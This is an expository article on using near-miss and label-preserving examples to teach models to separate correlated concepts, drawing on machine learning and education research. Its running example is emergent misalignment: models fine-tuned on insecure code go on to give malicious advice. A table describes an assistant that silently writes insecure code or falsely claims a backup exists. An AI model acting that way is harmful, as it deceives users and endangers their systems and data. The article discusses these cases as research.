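# Teaching AI models to separate correlated concepts with near-miss examples

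## What are correlated concepts, and what is a near miss?

In machine learning, correlated concepts are two properties that occur together in the training data more often than by chance, although either can occur without the other. A model trained on such data may treat the two as one. For example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that a standard classifier can learn to use the drain as a sign of the disease. It then does worse on undiagnosed patients, who have no drain yet.

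A near miss is an example that closely resembles the members of a category but falls outside it because of one or a few differences. The term comes from Patrick Winston, whose 1970 program learned concepts such as "arch" partly from near misses. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) gives the simpler example of a grandmother, who is a near miss for "grandfather" because only the sex is wrong. For "collapsed lung", a near miss would be an X-ray of a healed lung with the drain still in place. Training on such cases is meant to stop a model from treating the drain and the disease as the same thing.

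Language models have a similar problem. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that teaching a model to write insecure code can also lead it to give malicious advice on matters unrelated to code. Insecure code and malicious intent are the running example below.

### Fine-tuning, representations and spillover

A language model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a huge body of general text. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of a behaviour they want.

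Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but *LoRA* (2021) introduced a now common method that trains far fewer numbers. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to each layer of the model, which together make up a LoRA adapter. These additions are small because they are "low-rank", meaning that the product of two narrow matrices stands in for one large matrix. A full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, whereas a 1,000 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 1,000 matrix hold 8,000 between them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the count of trainable numbers by a factor of 10,000.

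A model turns each input text into a vector, a long list of internal activations, which is its representation of that input. Researchers can compare these vectors directly. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), for instance, scores the similarity of two sentences by the dot product of their vectors, which is large when the vectors point the same way.

Spillover is a change in behaviour on inputs that the training was not meant to affect. It occurred in Tülu 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's fine-tuning data include about 250 questions that credit someone with an invention they did not make, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers reject the premise. The finished model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this error to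 those questions. They also found the word "elucidate" about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model tends to answer formally worded prompts with code that nobody requested. They argue that fine-tuning data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely mark its full boundary.

### Four kinds of example, two of them missing

Two properties that can each be present or absent make four combinations. "Intent" here means the intent a reader would infer from the assistant's behavior, whether or not a model can really intend anything.

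| | Malicious intent | No malicious intent |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | A user asks for a function that copies a file. The assistant's code also lets everyone on the machine read, change and run the copy, and the assistant does not mention it. | A teacher asks for a file-copying function with dangerously open permissions, to show a class what the flaw looks like. The assistant writes it. |
| No insecure code | A user asks for a function that copies a file. The code is sound, but the assistant falsely adds that a backup already exists and the user can delete the original. | A user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies it and keeps the permissions tight. |

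The top-left example comes from Betley and colleagues' training data. The teacher's request is based on one of their control experiments, and the bottom row is made up for illustration.

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 examples from the "both" cell unacceptable and 1,000 from the "neither" cell acceptable. Two rules fit all 2,000 examples: "unacceptable if the code is insecure" and "unacceptable if the intent is malicious". Two million more examples from the same cells would not separate the rules, because they disagree only about the teacher's function and the false backup, neither of which is in the data. Fine-tuning a model to write answers, without labels, leaves the same ambiguity, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user while seeming to help" both describe the 1,000 answers in the "both" cell.

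Lee and colleagues formalize this with the ε-optimal set, which contains every function whose expected error on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. These functions make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so we can't choose between them even with fresh test data from the same source. In their example, cows are photographed on grass and camels on sand, so an animal classifier and a background classifier fit the photos equally well. One labeled photo of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. They also built a toy version, much like the table above, in which the training data are points from two opposite quadrants of a plane. A network with twenty separate outputs, trained to disagree with one another, learned straight-line boundaries that spanned the whole range the data allowed.

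### How much the missing cells change the correlation

The phi coefficient measures how strongly two yes-or-no properties go together. Write *a* for the number of examples with both properties, *d* for the number with neither, and *b* and *c* for the numbers with only one. Then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

A value of 1 means the properties are always present or absent together, and 0 means they have no association. When *a* equals *d* and *b* equals *c*, the formula simplifies to (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

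| Examples in each of "both" and "neither" | Examples in each of the other two cells | Calculation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 750 / 1,250 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 / 2,000 | 0 |

Filling only one of the empty cells lowers φ less than filling both. With 250 of the teacher's requests and no false backups, φ is 0.8, and with 1,000 it is still 0.5. Adding more requests would lower φ further, but never to zero.

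Phi describes only the data, so a model can still learn the wrong rule when phi is low or the right one when it is high. Logically, one counterexample is enough to refute a rule, and in some cases Lee and colleagues' method needed only one label. The method first trains several rules that fit the data, then uses labels from the new setting to choose among them. When the two properties were perfectly correlated in training, it did better with 4 of these labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The number of near misses needed therefore depends a great deal on how the model learns from them.

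Murray and colleagues tried filling this kind of gap in a language model's data. They trained models on examples of rejecting false inventions and accepting true ones, varying the number of each. Adding examples of true inventions or removing some of the false ones made the models less likely to deny true inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case.

### Near misses and their relatives

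Whether an example is a near miss depends on the category. The teacher's function belongs to "insecure code" but is a near miss for "malicious answer", because it has the flawed code without the intent. The false backup belongs to "malicious answer" and is a near miss for "insecure code".

A *minimal pair* is two examples that differ in only one respect, where that difference changes the right answer. Linguists use such pairs to test grammar. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a standard benchmark, "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that a misleading cue is identical in both halves of a pair, so a model that relies only on that cue must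 get one of them wrong.

A *counterfactual edit* is the smallest change to an existing example that flips its correct answer, and it is one way to make a minimal pair. Wang and colleagues start with a line from a film review, "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller". Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" makes the negative review positive, but BERT, a widely used language model of the time, still classified it as negative.

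*Hard negative* is a term from contrastive learning, which trains a model with a loss that pulls the representations of some pairs together and pushes those of others apart. A hard negative is an example from a different class that the model represents as similar to the current example. Wang and colleagues pair a sentence calling Batman a fictional superhero with a copy that calls him a real-life one. The sentences share nearly every word, so a model may well place their vectors close together, and the loss then pushes them apart. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) uses written prompts to produce hard negatives in bulk, including one that asks for one or two elements to be changed to give an opposing meaning. Strictly, though, a negative is hard because the model scores it as similar, so two sentences that a person would never confuse can qualify, and a careful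 counterfactual edit may not if the model already separates it from the original.

A *label-preserving pair* is two examples that differ on the surface but have the same right answer. Replacing "ultimately" with "lastly" in the film review leaves it just as negative, but BERT switched its answer to positive. BERT also missed a change to the same short line that did alter the right answer.

### Why label-preserving pairs are needed too

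*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls the first of these errors excessive invariance and the second excessive sensitivity, and treats them as complementary failures. Psychologists who study teaching make much the same division. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, define learning a concept as being able to tell new examples from non-examples and to generalise to new examples. Near misses exercise the first ability. A model can learn from them that a small change sometimes flips the answer without learning which small changes do.

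Training a model to ignore changes that preserve the label can make it worse at detecting changes that flip it. Wang and colleagues tested a method that perturbs the input slightly during training while holding the label fixed. On film reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy on label-preserving variants from 88.7% to 91.9% but lowered its accuracy on label-flipping edits from 89.8% to 87.7%. They suggest that the model may have learned to treat the few words carrying the negative judgement as noise.

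Counterfactual edits can also increase false alarms. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained BERT to detect sexism and hate speech, with and without these edits in the data. The edits improved overall scores. But among harmless posts that mention gender or identity, the share flagged as sexist rose from 16% to 37%, and the share flagged as hateful from 36% to 43%. On a second set of tests, however, the hate-speech model's false alarm rate fell from 24% to 8%. False alarms tended to be worst when the edits changed the gender and identity words, probably because the model learned to rely on those words and ignore their context. For hate speech, mixing in other kinds of edit reduced false alarms without hurting the overall score. All of these edits flipped the label, so the result supports using varied edits in general, and supports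 label-preserving pairs only indirectly.

There is a further reason, which is that edits are seldom as clean as the definition of a minimal pair requires. Feder and colleagues warn that people who rewrite sentences to remove one false cue may introduce another. Sometimes it is also unclear what the edit should touch: in moving a text from American to British English, "colors" plainly becomes "colours", but should "congress" become "parliament"? The running example has this weakness. If every harmless request for insecure code mentions a class, a model could learn that the word "class" makes insecure code acceptable. Label-preserving pairs that give the same innocent reason in different words, or mention a class in a request that is not innocent at all, would make that shortcut harder to learn. (The second sort are near misses in their own right.)

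### Three outcomes to measure

The most direct outcome of training is how the model behaves on new examples of the kinds that the training covered. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code, it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training.

Spillover appears in a model's behaviour outside the cases it was trained on. The same model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Success on the trained cases does not show how a model will behave elsewhere, and the two behaviours can change at different points in training. When Betley and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, they found that before step 40 its coding had begun to diverge from that of a model trained on secure code, but its answers to the other questions diverged only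 after about step 40.

The remaining outcome is a change in the model's internal representations, which can't be reliably inferred from behaviour. A fine-tuned model might stop giving malicious advice because insecure code and malice now correspond to different patterns of activation. Or the two concepts might be as entangled as before, and the model has only learned to withhold such advice in situations like those it trained on. Both models could behave the same on a test close to the training data, so researchers have to examine the activations directly. For instance, they can check whether the activations that distinguish insecure code from secure code also distinguish malicious advice from honest advice.

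## What does a near miss tell a learner that other examples do not?

A near miss differs from a correct example in only one way, so when a learner is told that it is wrong, that difference must be the reason. Winston's program, described in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, used such differences to learn what an arch is from a handful of toy-block scenes.

### Winston's arch program

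The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "brick A stands upright" and "brick A supports brick C". It kept one of these networks as its current model of an arch. When the teacher showed it a new scene with a label, it matched the two networks, listed the differences and revised the model. A short lesson goes like this:

| Scene | Label | Difference from the model | Change to the model |
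|---|---|---|---|
| Two upright bricks with a third lying across them | Arch | No model yet | The description becomes the model |
| The same bricks, with the third on the ground | Near miss | The "supports" relations are missing | The uprights *must* support the top |
| The first scene again, with the uprights pushed together | Near miss | "Touches" relations have appeared | The uprights *must not* touch |
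| The first scene again, with a wedge on top | Arch | The top is a wedge | The top can be any block of a broader type |

From the first arch alone, the program can't tell whether "supports" is essential or incidental, like the bricks' colour. It makes support a requirement after seeing a near miss without it. When the bricks touch in another near miss, the program forbids touching because the model lacks that relation. Winston teaches the same example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, where he stresses that the student learns something definite from a single example instead of 10,000 trials. Strictly, each near miss changes more than one relation, since both uprights lose their "supports" relation, but the lecture counts relations of the same kind as one difference.

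A program learns much less from a far miss. Rabold and colleagues use the example of a tower of cubes, which has one column instead of the arch's two, no gap, and no spanning piece. The teacher's "no" doesn't indicate which of these differences rule it out as an arch. If *k* properties differ and at least one of them is responsible, there are 2^*k* − 1 possible sets of responsible properties, which is 1 when *k* is 1 and 31 when *k* is 5.

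Positive examples and near misses also teach a learner different things. Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, describe a learner that keeps two descriptions of a concept. The lower description covers everything the learner already knows to belong, and the upper one marks how general the concept could still be. Only positive examples move the lower description, and only non-examples move the upper one. The concept is learned when the two meet. They proved that the order of the examples doesn't affect the final result, although a learner that sees all the positives first never has to retract a guess. They present Winston's program as an attempt at the same strategy.

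### Five features, worked through

Suppose examples have five yes-or-no features, written as a string of ones and zeros, and the concept is "features 1 and 2 are both present". The learner knows that the rule is a conjunction, so for each feature, the rule requires it to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it. That makes 3^5 = 243 possible rules.

| Example | Label | What the learner can conclude | Rules left |
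|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 | Yes | No rule can contradict this example | 32 |
| 11111 | Yes | Features 3, 4 and 5 are irrelevant | 4 |
| 01111 | No | Feature 1 is required | 2 |
| 10111 | No | Feature 2 is required | 1 |

The four rules left after the two positive examples are "1 and 2", "1 alone", "2 alone" and the empty rule, which accepts everything. The near miss 01111 satisfies both "2 alone" and the empty rule, so its negative label eliminates both. The far miss 00000 would eliminate only the empty rule, because the other three already reject it. In Young and colleagues' terms, the upper limit could then drop to either "1 alone" or "2 alone", and the example doesn't determine which.

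The advantage of a near miss grows with the number of required features. If there are *r* required features, the positive examples leave 2^*r* possible rules, and a negative example that lacks *m* of those features eliminates 2^(*r* − *m*) of them. With ten required features, a near miss that lacks one eliminates 512 of the 1,024 remaining rules, while an example that lacks all ten eliminates only one.

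Far misses cannot replace near misses, however many the learner sees. If a concept requires features 1 and 2, the wrong rule "2 alone" fails only on examples that have feature 2 and lack feature 1, so the learner has to see one of those to reject it. Similarly, if a concept requires ten features and the learner has dropped the tenth, only an example with the other nine but not the tenth can reveal the mistake.

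A near miss is useful because of what the learner already knows about the concept it nearly matches. Before the learner has seen any positives, 01111 and 00000 are equally informative, since each eliminates 32 of the 243 rules. Only nearness in the relevant features matters, so 01000 works exactly as well as 01111, although the two differ in their last three features.

### How many examples a teacher needs

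Goldman and Kearns (1992) generalized this kind of calculation in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. They call a list of labeled examples a teaching sequence if only one rule in the class fits all of them. The teaching dimension of a class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule needs the most examples. The sequence must work for any learner whose rule fits the examples. Otherwise, teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the choice of example identifies the rule.

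For conjunctions with *r* relevant features out of *n*, they proved that the shortest sequence has min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) examples. The case above needs four, so the table can't be shortened. Like the table, their construction starts with two positives that agree on the relevant features and disagree on all the others, then adds one near miss per relevant feature.

Their result for boxes extends the idea to numerical features. To teach a rectangle on a grid, the teacher shows two opposite corners as positives and one point just outside each of the four sides as negatives, six examples in all. In *d* dimensions, this takes 2 + 2*d* examples. A negative point far from the rectangle would let the learner place that side anywhere in between.

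A good sequence may be hard to find, though. Choosing the shortest one is equivalent to a well-known covering problem, in which each example "covers" the wrong rules that it eliminates, and it is NP-hard in general. (Picking whichever example eliminates the most remaining rules comes within a logarithmic factor of the best.)

Random data rarely contain pairs of examples that differ in only one feature. With 20 independent features, each present half the time, the chance that two examples differ in exactly one is 20 in 2^20, or about 1 in 52,000. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a data set without such close neighbours barely constrains how often a small change should alter the answer. A learner biased toward simple rules will then tend to pick one whose answer seldom changes, even when the correct answer changes much more often. Editing existing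 examples supplies the missing neighbours.

### When edits remove a misleading correlation

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the answer, because meaning comes from how words combine. Even "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative film reviews. They accept that a system built only to score real reviews should use the word, so their standard is more suitable for testing understanding than for building a working product.

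Bias in a dataset can be modeled as selective discarding. Suppose data collectors discard a share *r* of the examples in which a word appears with an unexpected label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the expected label is then 1 / (2 − *r*) instead of one half. Discarding half gives two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way does not change that share and only makes the bias easier to detect. Models pick up such biases. One test used SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other. A model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when its input was a single word strongly tied to that label than when it was a single word with a weak tie, though one-word inputs are unnatural.

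Now let editors change each example slightly and relabel it. Gardner and colleagues proved that, for a given word, the edited examples are free of bias in only three cases:

- the original data had no bias for that word
- every edit adds the word where it was absent and removes it where it was present
- edits flip the label half of the time.

Only the third option is left, because the collector can't count on unbiased data and nobody can write sensible text by inserting every absent word. To see why it works, suppose 300 reviews contain the word "family", 200 of them are positive, and the editors don't change that word.

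| What the editors do | Positive among the edited copies | Positive among originals and copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every label | 100 of 300 | 300 of 600 |
| Flip half of the labels, at random | 150 of 300 | 350 of 600 |
| Flip no labels | 200 of 300 | 400 of 600 |

Among the edited copies alone, flipping every label reverses the bias, whereas flipping half removes it. But if the developer keeps each original alongside its copy, flipping every label means that each untouched word appears equally often with both labels. Whether flipping every label is a problem therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the copies.

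The words that editors change are harder to deal with, because the proof assumes that whether an edit touches a word is independent of whether it flips the label, and a good near miss is designed to break that assumption. An editor who turns bad reviews into good ones by replacing "terrible" with "great" changes those words exactly when the label changes, so both words still predict the label perfectly. Gardner and colleagues say that human editing of language can't realistically meet the assumption. They offer the theorem as a guideline, suggesting that editors flip labels about half the time, avoid tying the flips to particular words, and check the results.

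The analysis covered two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median word had a flip rate of 0.43, and after editing almost no word had a detectable link to the answer. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews showed about as much word bias as the originals. The two data sets differ in many other ways, and the comparison measures the data, not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

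### What pairs can reveal about hidden factors

So far the learner has been given named features, but a neural network has to build its own from pixels or words, and it may mix two properties in one feature. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour, has its own coordinate, so that changing one factor changes only that coordinate.

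Plain examples can't guarantee this. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them that produce exactly the same data. The bell curve gives the simplest case. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution, and define

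*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / √2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √2.

Then *u* and *v* are also independent and standard normal. A model that uses *u* and *v* as its coordinates explains every image just as well as one that uses the true factors, even though *u* and *v* each mix the two factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not help, but also that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, which might favour the right solution in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

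A learner can reject the scrambled coordinates if it sees a pair of images and is told that only one factor changed between them. If two images differ only in *z*₁, by one unit, then *u* and *v* both change, by about 0.71 each. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Their learner sees pairs of images that share some factors, and it is told how many factors changed but not which. Given unlimited data and a smooth one-to-one relation between factors and images, every model that matches the pairs must be disentangled, apart from the order and scale of its coordinates. These pairs come without right answers, so they are not near misses, but they help for the same reason.

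The theorem also requires that, for each factor, two randomly drawn pairs have some chance of both leaving that factor, and no other, unchanged. With seven factors and one change per pair, any two pairs have at least five unchanged factors in common, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. Yet in the experiments, sparse changes worked best. Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, across five data sets, and the adaptive methods they designed for pairs consistently did better. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, had already worked out when pairs and other partial labels guarantee disentanglement and when they don't.

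Locatello and colleagues' method relies on the images being paired. It estimates which coordinates stayed the same within a pair and forces both images to share a single value for each. Shuffling the images and training on them one by one would lose the information about what each pair has in common. Labeled near misses are less sensitive to shuffling, because a label can eliminate a rule whatever order the examples come in.

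### When the factors are correlated

Those results assume independent factors, but correlated concepts are not independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use foot length and body height as their example. A disentangled model with independent coordinates would generate tall people with tiny feet as readily as tall people with large ones. The data contain few tall people with tiny feet, so the model assigns them too much probability, and a model that merges height and foot length into an overall "size" fits better. Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are correlated and the model's own coordinates are independent, only an entangled model can reach the best possible fit. Correlation therefore pushes models towards entanglement, whereas Locatello and colleagues' earlier theorem had shown only that nothing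 pushes them away from it.

They then trained 4,260 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. In one data set of simple 3D scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle and scored how hard the two were to separate in the model's list of numbers, with a higher score meaning more entanglement.

| Correlation in training | Size and viewing angle | Median of the uncorrelated pairs |
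|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller elsewhere. Under strong correlation, the score was 0.17 against 0.13 on a set of flat shapes, and 0.20 against 0.16 on images of a robot arm.

Träuble and colleagues fitted a correction to the trained models using 100 examples labeled with the true size and angle, which cut the 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs that differed in one factor also worked. On the 3D scenes, it often produced a perfect score on a standard measure of disentanglement, at every strength of correlation.

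This second result is striking because the pairs never broke the correlation. When a pair differed in size, the new size was still typical for that viewing angle, so the change was usually small. The previous section's remedy was to fill in the missing combinations. Here the models separated two correlated properties without seeing more of the rare combinations, because the method could use the knowledge that only one factor had changed. The method still needs some independent variation, and data in which insecure code and malice always occur together have none.

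Träuble and colleagues also found that a model can handle new combinations while its representation stays entangled. One model mixed size and angle across two coordinates, but it still reconstructed images with combinations of the two that were excluded from training. All of this evidence comes from small networks and simple images, and language models may well differ.

### Where the guarantees break down

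Winston's teacher knew what an arch was, but in many practical cases the teacher doesn't know which feature matters and has only a rule that sometimes fails. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose working backwards from such failures. For example, the customer-service rule "show empathy before discussing solutions" fails when a customer wants to know the refund amount and is annoyed by repeated sympathy. Comparing that case with one where the rule worked suggests that the missing feature is what the customer needs. If the two cases differ in several relevant ways, Li and Zhao recommend splitting them into several comparisons. They offer no experiments, and they accept that more than one feature may explain a failure, in which case an expert has to choose.

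Even when a developer knows which feature to change, it can be hard to change it without changing others. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies models that diagnose patients from clinical notes and may rely on the writing style of the caregiver who wrote them. The paper's remedy is to rewrite each note as every other caregiver would have written it, while keeping the diagnosis the same. It shows that if the rewrites are perfect, training on the enlarged data amounts to training on data in which style and diagnosis are unrelated. But if one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, a language model that imitates this caregiver's notes may mistake the high readings for part of the style and insert false ones into other patients' notes. To prevent this, the developer needs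 records of whatever influences both who writes a note and what it contains.

An unnoticed second change does similar damage in the five-feature case. If the teacher overlooks a sixth feature, perhaps the length of the text, that is present in both positives and absent from both near misses, five rules fit all four examples, including "feature 6 alone". A single extra positive without feature 6, such as 110000, leaves only the correct rule. That example forms a label-preserving pair with 110001, which gives a more exact reason for mixing such pairs with near misses. Locatello and colleagues saw a related failure in their 2020 experiments. When several factors had changed but they identified only one to the method, its performance fell, most of all on data sets with many factors.

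Deciding what counts as one change also takes judgement. Rabold and colleagues define a near miss as a case that fits a minimally altered version of the rule but not the rule itself, and they let what counts as minimal depend on the subject. For example, they change "grandfather" to "grandson" by reversing two parent relations together, because reversing only one would not describe a grandson.

Finally, the learner must be able to represent the relevant feature, and must not consider too many other rules. If Winston's program had no way to record that two bricks touch, the arch and the near miss with touching uprights would have had identical descriptions and opposite labels. A learner that is too flexible may need many more examples. Goldman and Kearns describe a class that contains the rule "everything qualifies" and, for each possible example, a rule that excludes only that example. To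 teach "everything qualifies", the teacher must show every example, since each one eliminates only the rule that excludes it. The five-feature case needed just four examples because the learner was limited to conjunctions. If it could use any assignment of yes and no to the 32 possible strings, those four examples would leave 2^28 rules, about 268 million. Large neural networks are closer to this flexible learner, so which of the remaining rules they adopt depends on their architecture and earlier training.

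## Do near misses help people tell similar concepts apart?

Near misses often help people tell similar concepts apart, as long as they notice how the examples differ. The proofs in the previous section assume a learner that registers every feature of every example and forgets nothing. People overlook features and may forget one example before they see the next, so how the examples are arranged matters as well as which ones are chosen.

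### Lessons with matched non-examples

In 1969, Susan Markle and Philip Tiemann recommended teaching a concept with examples that vary widely in irrelevant features and non-examples that each lack one critical feature. Layng (2018), in *Tutorial*, says the method he teaches draws partly on their work. Athabasca University's *About this Exercise* cites a 1980 study by Carnine to support showing each example beside a non-example that lacks a single critical feature.

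In 1972, Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill tested how the choice of examples affects the mistakes students make when learning a concept. The concept was trochaic metre, in which a stressed syllable comes before an unstressed one, as in "Tyger Tyger, burning bright". Students who saw only hard examples, with no closely matched non-examples, over-generalised and accepted verse in other metres. Students who saw only easy examples under-generalised and rejected trochaic lines that were harder to recognise. When all the examples shared an irrelevant feature, students tended to treat it as part of the concept.

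The over-generalisers lacked both easy examples and matched non-examples, so we can't attribute their errors to either omission alone. The under-generalisers did have matched non-examples, so near misses apparently could not make up for a narrow choice of positive examples.

In a more recent experiment, Williams and colleagues taught adults a new concept from pictures. One group saw only correct examples, and two others also saw non-examples, some very similar to the correct examples and some very different. *Using must‐have and can‐have features to improve conceptual learning*, a summary for practitioners from Behaviorist Book Club, reports that adding close non-examples helped people retain the concept better and apply it more broadly.

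### Why comparison makes a difference visible

People find it easier to say how two things differ when the things are similar. In 1994, Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman gave people a list of word pairs and a few minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could. People listed differences for more of the similar pairs, such as "hotel" and "motel", than of the dissimilar ones. Gentner and Markman proposed that people first line up what two things have in common. A car has four wheels and a motorcycle has two, which is an *alignable difference* because both vehicles have wheels. A near miss matches the real example in almost every respect, so the one difference is easy to notice.

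Comparing analogous cases also makes their common structure easier to see. For this reason, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe it as the best-established way to help people apply an idea to a new situation. Gick and Paterson (1992) found that a contrasting story could also help if it differed from the others in a way that mattered to the solution.

The two kinds of comparison may teach different skills. In *Near-Miss versus Surface-Different Comparisons in Analogical Learning and Generalization*, Nokes and Ross (2007) taught 30 students four principles of probability, using worked examples followed by practice problems. Some practice problems kept the worked example's story but swapped the roles of the objects. For example, a problem about players choosing shirts might become one about a coach choosing a player for each shirt. Other practice problems also changed the story.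 Nokes and Ross call the same-story problems near misses, but these are still examples of the same principle. The swap changes only which number goes where in the formula.

In one part of the test, students received the right formula and had to put the numbers in the right places. In the other, they had to choose the right formula from four.

| Students | Practice problems | Placing the numbers | Choosing the formula |
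|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Same story, roles swapped | 96% | 91% |
| Stronger | New story, roles swapped | 93% | 79% |
| Weaker | Same story, roles swapped | 90% | 46% |
| Weaker | New story, roles swapped | 79% | 58% |

Weaker students were better at placing the numbers after practice that kept the story the same (*d* = 0.51, where *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), and better at choosing the formula after practice that changed the story (*d* = 0.32). These students seem to have needed to see a principle in more than one setting to recognise when it applies, and label-preserving pairs are meant to provide that variety. The stronger students, however, chose formulas better after same-story practice. These differences are tentative because each group had about 15 students, and there were only two test problems of each type per kind of practice.

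### Does it help to alternate between similar categories?

Another way to encourage comparison is to reorder the same examples. A teacher can block them, showing all the examples of one category before moving to the next, or interleave them so that categories alternate. Interleaving puts members of different categories side by side, so if the categories are similar, each example is followed by something close to a near miss.

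In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) found that students learned to recognize artists' styles better when different artists' paintings were interleaved than when each artist's paintings were shown together in a block. They had expected the opposite, because seeing one artist's works in a row should make the style easier to notice. They showed 120 students 72 landscapes and skyscapes by 12 mostly little-known artists, each for three seconds with the artist's name below. Six artists' paintings were blocked, and the other six artists' paintings were interleaved. The students then had to name the artist of paintings they had not seen before. In the first round of this test, they were right 61% of the time for the interleaved artists and 35% for the blocked ones (*d* = 0.99). Another 72 students saw the paintings either all interleaved or all blocked, and the two groups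 scored 59% and 36%, respectively.

To check whether interleaving had only helped students remember artists' names, Kornell and Bjork asked 80 more students whether each new painting was by any of the artists they had studied. Half of the test paintings were by other artists with similar styles. Students recognised 77% of new paintings by interleaved artists and 67% of those by blocked artists, so the benefit did not depend on recalling names. But they mistook the lookalikes for the work of a studied artist about equally often in both conditions. Interleaving had helped them recognise new members of a category but not reject near misses. They had seen nothing by the lookalikes' artists, so alternating among the 12 studied artists gave them no practice at telling those artists' work from the lookalikes.

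Most students misjudged which arrangement had helped them more. In the first experiment, 78% did better with interleaving, yet 78% said blocking had been at least as good.

#### When blocking wins

Some earlier experiments had favoured blocking. Carvalho and Goldstone (2013), in *Putting category learning in order*, suspected that the better order depends on how similar the categories are. They asked 76 students to sort blob-shaped "alien cells" into species, each defined by one curved segment of the outline. Some students saw blobs that were alike in almost everything else, whether or not they belonged to the same species. For the rest, blobs of the same species shared only the defining segment, and blobs of different species shared nothing. Every student learned some species in a mostly interleaved order, with the species changing on 75% of trials, and others in a mostly blocked order,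 with a change on 25%.

On new blobs, interleaving worked better for the similar species and blocking worked better for the dissimilar ones, with a sizeable gap between the two effects (*d* = 0.76). Carvalho and Goldstone argue that people tend to compare each example with the one before it, attending to differences when the two belong to different categories and to shared features when they belong to the same one. On this account, interleaving helps when everything looks alike and differences are hard to find, while blocking helps when members of a category have little in common and shared features are hard to find.

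A teacher who relied on practice scores would have missed the advantage of interleaving, which appeared only in the test on new blobs. Blocking gave higher practice scores for both types of species, perhaps at least partly because repeating the previous answer is right 75% of the time in blocked practice.

There is stronger evidence for interleaving similar categories than for blocking dissimilar ones. When Carvalho and Goldstone kept the previous blob on the screen beside the current one, interleaving kept its advantage but blocking lost its own. A third experiment, which used only dissimilar species and showed the right answers from the start, again favoured blocking overall. In *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning*, Carvalho and Goldstone (2014) tested students both immediately and a day later. Interleaving again helped with similar species at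 both times, but neither order was clearly better for dissimilar ones.

A meta-analysis of 59 studies by Brunmair and Richter (2019) found that interleaving had a moderate overall benefit of 0.42 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for paintings (0.67) than for mathematics (0.34), and blocking was better for learning words. Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other, as Carvalho and Goldstone's account predicts.

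#### Contrast or a longer gap?

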